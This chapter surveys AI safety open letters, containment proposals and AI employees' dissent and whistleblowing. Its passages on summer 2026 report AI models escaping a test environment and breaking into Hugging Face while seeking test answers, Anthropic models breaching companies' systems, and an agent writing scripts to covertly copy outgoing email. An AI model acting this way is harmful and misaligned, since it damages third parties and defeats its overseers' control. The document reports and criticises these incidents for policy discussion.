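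The institute held another meeting in 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Leaders of AI laboratories were among those who agreed, according to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* One principle was that developers should cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety in a race. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution created no legal duties, and the laboratories went on competing.

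### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its best-known letter, in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute lists 31,810 signatures. Greg Otto of the news site CyberScoop writes that the leading companies did not heed the request, and The Decoder concludes that the letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

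In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered the pause letter with a letter of their own. They found some of its language alarmist, but shared some of its concerns, promised rules for powerful general models and called for an international summit. The pause letter probably had some influence on them, since they mentioned it by name. But it can't have given legislators the idea of regulating general-purpose AI, because European governments had already proposed rules for it in 2022.

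The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it with Hinton and Bengio. Signing was easy because the statement proposed no measure that would burden any of them. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence out to the European Parliament. Few scientific statements get that much attention, but this one gave legislators no guidance on what to do.

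Other computing professionals told the public not to panic. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional society for computing, published a letter whose signatories expected AI to help people in their work and health care. Fortune (2023) quotes BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, as saying that the technology community did not believe in "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords" and wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build AI. Within two months, the public had heard nearly opposite messages from people with similar credentials.

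### Larger requests and fewer executives

The scientists' requests then became more specific. In September 2024, a group of them asked each country to set up an authority to respond to AI incidents, and asked governments to create an international body in the long run. Fortune (2024) reports that this body would make states adopt minimum safety measures, including "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". A tripwire is a warning sign that obliges a developer to stop or take precautions.

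A year later more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called for binding international "red lines" by the end of 2026, such as a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and employees of several other companies signed. But Jackson (2025) noted in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* that Musk, who had signed the pause letter, had not signed this call, and neither had Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both signed the sentence about extinction. She thought the crucial difference from those earlier statements was that this one called for binding regulation.

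The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task) until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute lists 134,015 signatures. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (Fortune, 2025).

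Prince Harry can't judge whether a machine is controllable, but he has as much standing as a professor on the statement's other condition, public consent. Bengio divided the roles similarly when he signed. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes him as wanting scientists to work out how to design AI that cannot harm people, and the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". No government has adopted the prohibition, and the leading companies have kept building more capable systems.

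### Advising governments without recommending anything

At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, with Bengio as chair. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, each with about 100 expert contributors. Both summarise what researchers know about the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and the available safeguards, and assess the strength of the evidence. Like the reports of the United Nations' climate panel, they don't recommend policies.

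This restraint lets scientists who disagree about a pause write a report together, and it gives officials less reason to suspect lobbying. It also leaves governments to decide how much risk the public should accept. But an official who has to choose a safeguard may want to know which one the experts would choose. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly in this field, and Bengio's team published two short updates in the autumn of 2025 rather than wait for the next edition.

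Nobody can point to a law that exists only because of the report, but governments evidently find this kind of report useful, because the United Nations now has its own scientific panel on AI. The panel presented its first report to the General Assembly in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel treated loss of control as a practical threshold that a developer crosses when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

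### The break-in at Hugging Face

By then the threshold was no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards for the test. Two models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and told law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its testing.

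This was a full loss of control, because OpenAI found out about the break-in too late to stop it. According to Hindustan Times, the break-in took place on 11–13 July and OpenAI first became suspicious on 19 July. In 1960, Wiener had warned of this kind of delay.

Other companies then checked their own tests. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek report, says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies' systems, because a partner's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Two of the affected companies learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. Meta confirmed a similar case in August. These discoveries probably did more than any letter to make governments take loss of control seriously, but they also gave scientists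 something specific to ask for in their next letters.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create ways for companies to slow AI development together. The Future of Life Institute reports that the number of signatures later passed 1,300. The signatories were mostly asking for the ability to slow down, though some headlines called the letter a demand for a slowdown. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started another laboratory, Thinking Machines, added a comment to his signature. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the letter helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" as AI speeds up AI research.

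A public warning can turn a privately shared opinion into common knowledge. An engineer who would like her company to slow down may keep quiet because she assumes that rival engineers would race ahead. Once a thousand people at competing companies have signed the same statement, she knows that many rivals share her worry, and they know that she knows. That makes an agreement to slow down easier to propose, but it doesn't create one. A company that slows down alone still loses customers, so the signatories needed an outside party that could hold every company to the same pace. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing such arrangements before the government got involved.

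Legislators heard from others in the same fortnight. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists a statement by economists who wanted stronger regulation, a plea from Nvidia and other large technology firms not to ban open-source models, and an essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea. If Congress had acted that summer, it would have been very hard to tell whose advice it had followed.

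In September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The title suggests that the employees' letter had given executives language they could use, and had perhaps made it safer for them to speak publicly. Amodei may also have held the view for some time, and his staff may have learned it from him.

Hinton, Bengio and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped write a paper that same month on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which Dietterich and Horvitz had doubted in 2015. The mix of authors is unusual because Pachocki directs research at one of the companies that could cause such an explosion.

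### The October letter

On 13 October AI researchers and computer security specialists published an open letter on containment, which means limiting what an AI system can reach. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that scientists drafted it after talking to people in both fields. Nearly 70 Canadians signed it, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). Russell also signed, as did Ron Rivest of MIT, who helped invent one of the most widely used encryption methods.

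Newspapers reported different numbers of names because the list kept growing. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, an agency report from the first day, gives more than 200. The Standard's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, from the same day, gives around 400, from 34 countries. InfoCom found 499 names on the list by 19 October.

The signatories asked for three things, which RTTNews's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes at length:

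- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt much more reliable containment at once, and should "initially default to air gapping" the models, which means cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks.
- An international body should set standards for giving such models more access safely, and keep a record of containment failures.
- Companies must report every security incident that involves such a failure to this body, which would eventually make it public.

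Air gapping would have prevented the break-ins, provided that somebody checked it. OpenAI had meant its test environment to be closed, and Anthropic's partner left one connected by accident, so intending to isolate a model isn't enough. The request is harder to apply to a model in use. Many customers pay for AI systems because the systems can look things up and act online, which they couldn't do behind an air gap. The signatories seem to have recognized this, since the standards would let developers reconnect a model. They thought that the more freedom a model has, the better its developers should be able to predict what it will do.

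Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the proposed record of incidents with the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) adds his view that countries could share reports without having the same regulations. The need may be even greater with AI, because its incidents are easier to hide or miss than an airliner crash. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models entered did not know it had happened. But air accident investigators have legal powers to seize wreckage and question crews. Infobae, an Argentine news site, points out that the letter did not settle who would run the new body, who would pay for it or how anyone would make companies report to it. Scientists had already asked for an international body two years earlier, in 2024.

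### Why LeCun was not on the list

LeCun did not sign, and he doesn't seem to have explained why. The Standard mentions only his view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential threat to humanity. He had set out that view twelve days earlier in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, summarises his diagnosis as leaky sandboxes (closed test environments). According to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an Argentine column on the interview, LeCun said that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked.

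The signatories largely agreed with LeCun about the leaks. They called the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But they also wanted research on making the models more predictable. If LeCun is right that the agents did what people asked, this is less reassuring than he suggests, because a machine that takes "solve this test" as permission to break into another company's systems has the fault that Dietterich and Horvitz named after the sorcerer's apprentice. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do that, and a better sandbox would have contained the fault but not fixed it.

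LeCun may have objected to the remedy, an international body that would set rules for tests inside laboratories, because it would regulate research. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), a French account of his dispute with Amodei, says that he wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI and leave research alone.

### What governments and companies did next

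Several events that reporters mentioned alongside the October letter had happened before it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters the previous Friday that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. On the Sunday, the Trump administration had lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers in September. The board would oversee testing and include a way to report incidents, so it closely resembles what the scientists wanted, but the letter can't have prompted it. Solomon and the scientists were probably both reacting to the summer's break-ins.

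The closest thing to a response came on 9 November, when President Macron held a remote meeting with governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the companies promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. They also supported outside evaluations that cover loss of control, with the less sensitive results listed in a public directory. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

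Companies have been less willing to share information when others control what is published. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish summary, Reuters reported on the day of the October letter that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with information from their laboratories, weeks after agreeing to let them in. OpenAI did disclose another incident on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them. This disclosure was useful, but OpenAI chose what to reveal and when, and the signatories had asked for reporting that would not depend on such choices.

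### Attention, money and law

The letters have been most successful at attracting attention. Von der Leyen quoted one, members of the European Parliament answered another, and news sites from Hong Kong to Argentina covered the October letter. But even this effect is easy to overstate, because ChatGPT had about 100 million users before anyone wrote the pause letter, and people who had tried it could already see that AI was advancing.

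There is much less evidence that warnings have raised money for safety research. After the grants of 2015, the most promising case is Britain, which in April 2023 put £100 million into a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The money came a month after the pause letter, but the government had announced the taskforce nine days before the letter appeared. In 2024, Hinton, Bengio and others again urged governments to act and judged that research on AI safety was still seriously lacking, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Researchers now appeal to funders more directly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a meeting in May 2026 that included people from Chinese universities, Huawei and Japan's safety institute, and its stated purpose is to drive public and private investment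 in safety research. It is too early to say whether any investment has followed.

No open letter has clearly produced a binding rule. In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed a Californian bill on the most advanced models, but the governor vetoed it the next month. He then commissioned a report from a group led by two computer scientists and a legal scholar. The report helped to shape a narrower law, signed in September 2025, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. In Europe, Bengio helped to lead the drafting of a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, which include reporting serious incidents. In both places computer scientists influenced the law more when officials gave them a formal role than when they petitioned from outside.

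These laws contain part of what the October signatories wanted, but companies report to a regulator, which does not have to tell the public. California's law also counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, so it might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. No federal law in the United States deals specifically with such models. The Trump administration preferred the voluntary accord that six technology companies had signed at the White House in September, even though the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in.

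Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. If so, letters play a small part. The months after July fit this fairly well, since governments moved faster than they had after any letter. But they still produced promises rather than laws, so either the break-in was too small a crisis or a crisis isn't enough. Petitions may matter most after a crisis, because ministers in a hurry tend to take up proposals that are already written. Without that pressure, the process is slow. The call for red lines set a deadline of the end of 2026, but in late November Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that the United Nations was still urging countries towards a common framework.

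### Are the warnings advertisements?

Some critics think that warning about AI is also a way of selling it. If a company says its product could end the world, investors may conclude that the product is extremely powerful. LeCun accuses executives such as Altman and Amodei of spreading fear so that governments will restrict open-source AI and leave the executives' companies with a profitable monopoly. He also has an interest in the matter, since he now runs a company developing an alternative to language models.

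*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter OpenAI published in August 2026, fits this criticism rather well. It warned of a "limited window" before AI made cyberattacks far more common. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that more than 100 companies backed it. The letter asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to widen access to "defensive capabilities", which some of the signatories sell. OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face the month before. The warning may still be correct, because hospitals and waterworks do have weak defences and the American government had cut about a third of the staff of its cybersecurity agency. Readers can check such a claim against the views of people who have nothing to sell.

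The October letter is much harder to explain as advertising. Most of its reported signatories work at universities, and they accused the developers of irresponsibility. They wanted the most capable models kept off the internet and every failure made public.

Another complaint, which researchers can test, is that warnings distract from present harms. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied to the pause letter. They argued that talk of hypothetical minds drew attention away from how companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission to build AI, and from the growing power of a few firms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read headlines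 about AI catastrophes became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

That is good evidence about the public, although reading a few headlines differs from living through years of coverage. It doesn't show what happens in a parliament or a research council, where time and money are limited and an hour spent on superintelligence can't be spent on biased lending software. The complaint is therefore a fairer criticism of the 2025 statement, which concerned machines that nobody had built, than of the October 2026 letter, which concerned companies that AI models had already broken into.

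## Should those inside AI companies stay, object or leave?

An employee who criticises her own AI company may lose her job, her shares and her friends there, while a professor who signs an open letter about AI companies rarely risks much. But the employee knows far more about what the company is doing, and she can refuse to help. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. Some leave, which he called exit. Others try to change it, for example by complaining to a manager or organising a petition, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slow to leave. It can lead them to speak up, because they want the organisation to improve, but it can also lead them to stay, say nothing and hope things get better.

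Hirschman noticed that exit (leaving an organisation) can weaken voice (objecting from within), because the members who care most are often the first to go. But managers also listen more carefully to someone who might leave. Leaving does not always get people away from the problem. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school still have to live among the people it educates. Similarly, an AI researcher who fears that her company will cause a catastrophe would suffer from it wherever she worked. If she wants to help prevent it, and not only avoid contributing to it, she has to work out whether she can do more inside the company or outside.

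### Protest at Google

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in video from drones. Google was helping under a contract that most of its staff knew nothing about. After they found out in early 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in which they wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. That June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

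The protesters got most of what they had asked for, but they didn't stop Project Maven. Other companies took over the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave one of them, Palantir, a contract worth up to $480 million for a system that grew out of Maven. Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025. It had also become less tolerant of protest, firing about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. The 2018 protests therefore changed what Google was willing to do for nearly seven years but had little effect on what the Pentagon could buy.

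In 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who led the company's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google's staff from it. She had written the paper with Mitchell, Emily Bender and others. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest, but Google did not take Gebru back. Two months later it fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules.

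Gebru's offer to leave was the kind of threat Hirschman thought would make managers listen, but Google used it to end the argument. A threat to leave only works if the company would rather make the change than lose the person. In 2018 Google could give up one fairly small contract, and keeping it might have driven away many more engineers. Gebru, by contrast, was criticising a technology that Google already used in its search engine and was about to rely on much more.

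By 2024 some employees were complaining that they could not speak freely even after they left. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing such promises and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after every other channel has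 failed.

### Who can act on a concern

Most engineers who object to their work never appear in a newspaper. David Widder, whose interviews with AI engineers showed how they left ethical questions to others in the supply chain, also studied this larger group. For *It's About Power* (2023), he and three colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers worked on five continents, and their workplaces included nonprofits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. Earlier researchers had mostly asked how engineers apply a given principle, such as fairness, but Widder and his colleagues let people name their own concerns. These included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising, and ranged from a simple bug to doubts that their industry should exist at all.

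What an engineer could do depended largely on what she risked losing. Refusing a task or resigning was harder for people who had no savings or whose right to live in the country depended on the job. An engineer's options also depended on what the company would lose. A manager will usually let an engineer fix a bug, but an engineer who objects to the product itself is asking the company to give up income. Even engineers in relatively good positions often could not get their concerns resolved. Widder and colleagues concluded that people who want to improve ethics in computing should help engineers gain collective power, because teaching them to recognise problems is not enough.

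Engineers with strong concerns were probably more willing to take part, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. But its explanation fits the case of the junior researcher who kept quiet about face-swapping software.

### What the law protects

A law against retaliation can reduce what employees risk by reporting a danger. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026 and forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also set up an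 anonymous channel for such reports and update the employee monthly.

The law has two large gaps. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while training a model may have no protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group. The law also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

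Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect AI companies' current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal a model, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. The last category addresses a complaint from 2024 that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but the risks that worried the signatories were still legal. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January.

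Congress could also weaken the Californian law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The clause described in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers transparency, audits and incident reports, so it may leave California's protection for whistleblowers in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors was rewriting it in November so that stricter state laws would survive. Other states have been slow to copy California. A Utah bill that would have let whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

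The European Union has broader rules. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But a report has to concern a breach of the law, and most people who train frontier models work in America or Britain.

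None of these laws makes it easy to find out why a company fired someone. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI cited only the way he communicated with METR and gave no details, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni denied leaking company secrets.

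OpenAI's research leaders answered that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Their statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, and said that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The company gave no more detail, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right.

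The Californian law might cover Korbak's warnings to his own managers, but probably not his conversations with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. If an employee can show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That helps in court, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, former colleagues have to guess what happened, and even if OpenAI acted properly, some may decide it is safer not to talk to outside evaluators.

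### Resignations in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and left the industry, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed no rival would be as careful, so they felt they had to reach superintelligence first. *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that he called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its staff messaging software).

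Complaint inside Anthropic increased after Coxon resigned, at least at first, although Hirschman's theory would lead us to expect less once a critic had gone. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, although he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Both stayed. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes a group chat in which one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", and reports that some AI workers were urging executives to pause development. Coxon's views were evidently common among his colleagues, and his resignation made it easier for them to say so.

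It is harder to say whether Coxon changed what the companies did. That same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on the Saturday Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman had already said in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, that developers might need to pace AI. Coxon may have led the executives to act sooner, but they had been moving in that direction since the summer.

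David Robinson left OpenAI later that autumn after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for the Atlantic, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he criticised releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, his two main demands were that AI companies rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that nobody build much more capable systems until researchers can make sure that such systems behave well when unobserved.

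Robinson had considered staying to fight for these changes. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian summary of an interview with him, says that he and his colleagues were so busy with systems already under way that they had hardly any time for larger reforms. He decided that pressure from outside would do more. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and it had shelved a model's release in September. That doesn't fully answer his point, because a company can stop in an emergency and still leave its safety staff too little time to prevent the next one.

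Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an organisation that checks AI companies' systems, whereas Coxon gave up work on AI altogether. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explained that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) lists what Benton wants from the companies, including reports of near-misses and independent checks that they meet minimum standards. If more researchers take their knowledge to outside evaluators, as Benton did, those evaluators will find it easier to know what to ask for.

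Yoshua Bengio went further and asked other people to leave. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is an open letter, dated 8 October, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that one company or country has to win because the others would be worse, since in his view none of them is ready to build such systems safely.

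Bengio invited his readers to join efforts like LawZero, his own nonprofit, to which he said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He was therefore recruiting as well as advising, though this doesn't refute his argument. LawZero and similar groups could not employ everyone who might take his advice, so many readers who left would have to find work elsewhere.

### The case for staying

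Bengio conceded that employees have "real reasons to continue", above all because they have far more information and resources than the public. Outsiders often can't study the newest models until a company releases them. Without help from people at OpenAI, including Korbak, METR's investigators couldn't have learned how hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. Employees can also object to a plan before the company carries it out. And if the most worried people leave, somebody less worried may take over their safety work.

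These reasons apply to some jobs much more than others. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, and can delay a launch when she finds it, may do more good inside than anywhere else. Coxon's job was to help make models more capable, so by staying he would have added to the problem he feared. Safety work can also add to that problem. If a team finds a way to stop agents from escaping a test environment, the company can safely resume training, and may then train something more dangerous. Whether the team has made the world safer depends partly on how the company uses the time it saves.

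People may also stay for bad reasons. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, because each thought he could prevent something worse by remaining. The more disastrous the policy became, the more important it seemed for someone sensible to stay. This argument can never justify leaving, because it grows stronger as an organisation gets worse. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on making their own part of it as safe as possible.

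An employee can protect herself against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave. She might resolve to go if the company stops cooperating with outside evaluators or releases a model over its safety team's objections. Sharing these conditions with a friend who doesn't work in AI would help, since a person with valuable shares can easily find a reason why the latest breach doesn't count.

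### "Someone else will do it"

Anyone who thinks of refusing soon meets the replaceability argument:

1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. If someone else will do it, my refusal prevents no harm.
3. Therefore, my refusal prevents no harm.

In 1947, Norbert Wiener faced the argument that refusing to help would make no difference, because the man who wanted his paper on missiles could get it from the government. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the argument stronger in 1973 with a hypothetical case. George, an unemployed chemist with small children, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he thinks are wrong. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research much more enthusiastically. On a simple count of consequences, George should take the job. Williams thought this left out George's special connection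 to what he himself does, and that George can't treat his deepest commitments as one preference among many.

Williams may be right about George's integrity, but a researcher can reject the argument without agreeing with him, because the first premise is rarely quite true. Companies need time to find a replacement, and the new person may be less skilled or may leave another project short. Suppose that 200 engineers are working on a new AI model and expect to finish it in 50 weeks, which makes 10,000 engineer-weeks of work. All of them are equally productive, and the company can replace anyone in six weeks. If *n* engineers refuse on the same day, the project loses 6*n* engineer-weeks. Since a full team does 200 engineer-weeks of work each week, the delay in weeks is

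6*n* / 200.

One engineer's refusal delays the project by 0.03 weeks, or a little over an hour of a 40-hour week. Twenty refusals delay it by three working days, and a hundred by three weeks. On these assumptions, acting together gives nobody extra influence, because each person still adds about an hour of delay.

But a company that can replace one specialist in six weeks can't necessarily replace a hundred in the same time, because the same few people have to interview and train the new hires. If a hundred engineers leave and the company can bring in only ten replacements every six weeks, the last ten posts stay empty for 60 weeks. The project loses 3,300 engineer-weeks of work, compared with 600 if every post were filled in six weeks.

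| Engineers who refuse | Delay if the company replaces everyone in six weeks | Delay if it can replace ten every six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about an hour | about an hour |
| 20 | 3 working days | 4½ working days |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 16½ weeks |

In the last column, a hundred engineers cause 550 times as much delay as one. Each adds more than five times the delay she would have caused alone, because she also makes the others harder to replace. The effect on bargaining may be larger still, since no manager would change a safety policy to avoid an hour's delay, but many would at least meet to discuss it if the delay were four months.

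The delay in a real project could be longer or shorter. Engineers are not all equally productive, and if the hundred include everyone who understands how to keep a large training run going, the project may stop altogether. The company could shorten the delay by moving people from other teams or letting AI systems write more of the code. The figures also measure only delay. Four months would be valuable if the company or a government used them to improve safety, but worth much less if the remaining engineers finished the same model later.

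A more serious difficulty is that if a hundred people stop work at one company, its competitors carry on and may catch up. Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both hold back than if they both compete. The Irish Times adds that executives fear breaking competition law if they agree to slow down. Employees who stop work together therefore need their counterparts at other companies to do the same.

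### A promise to stop together

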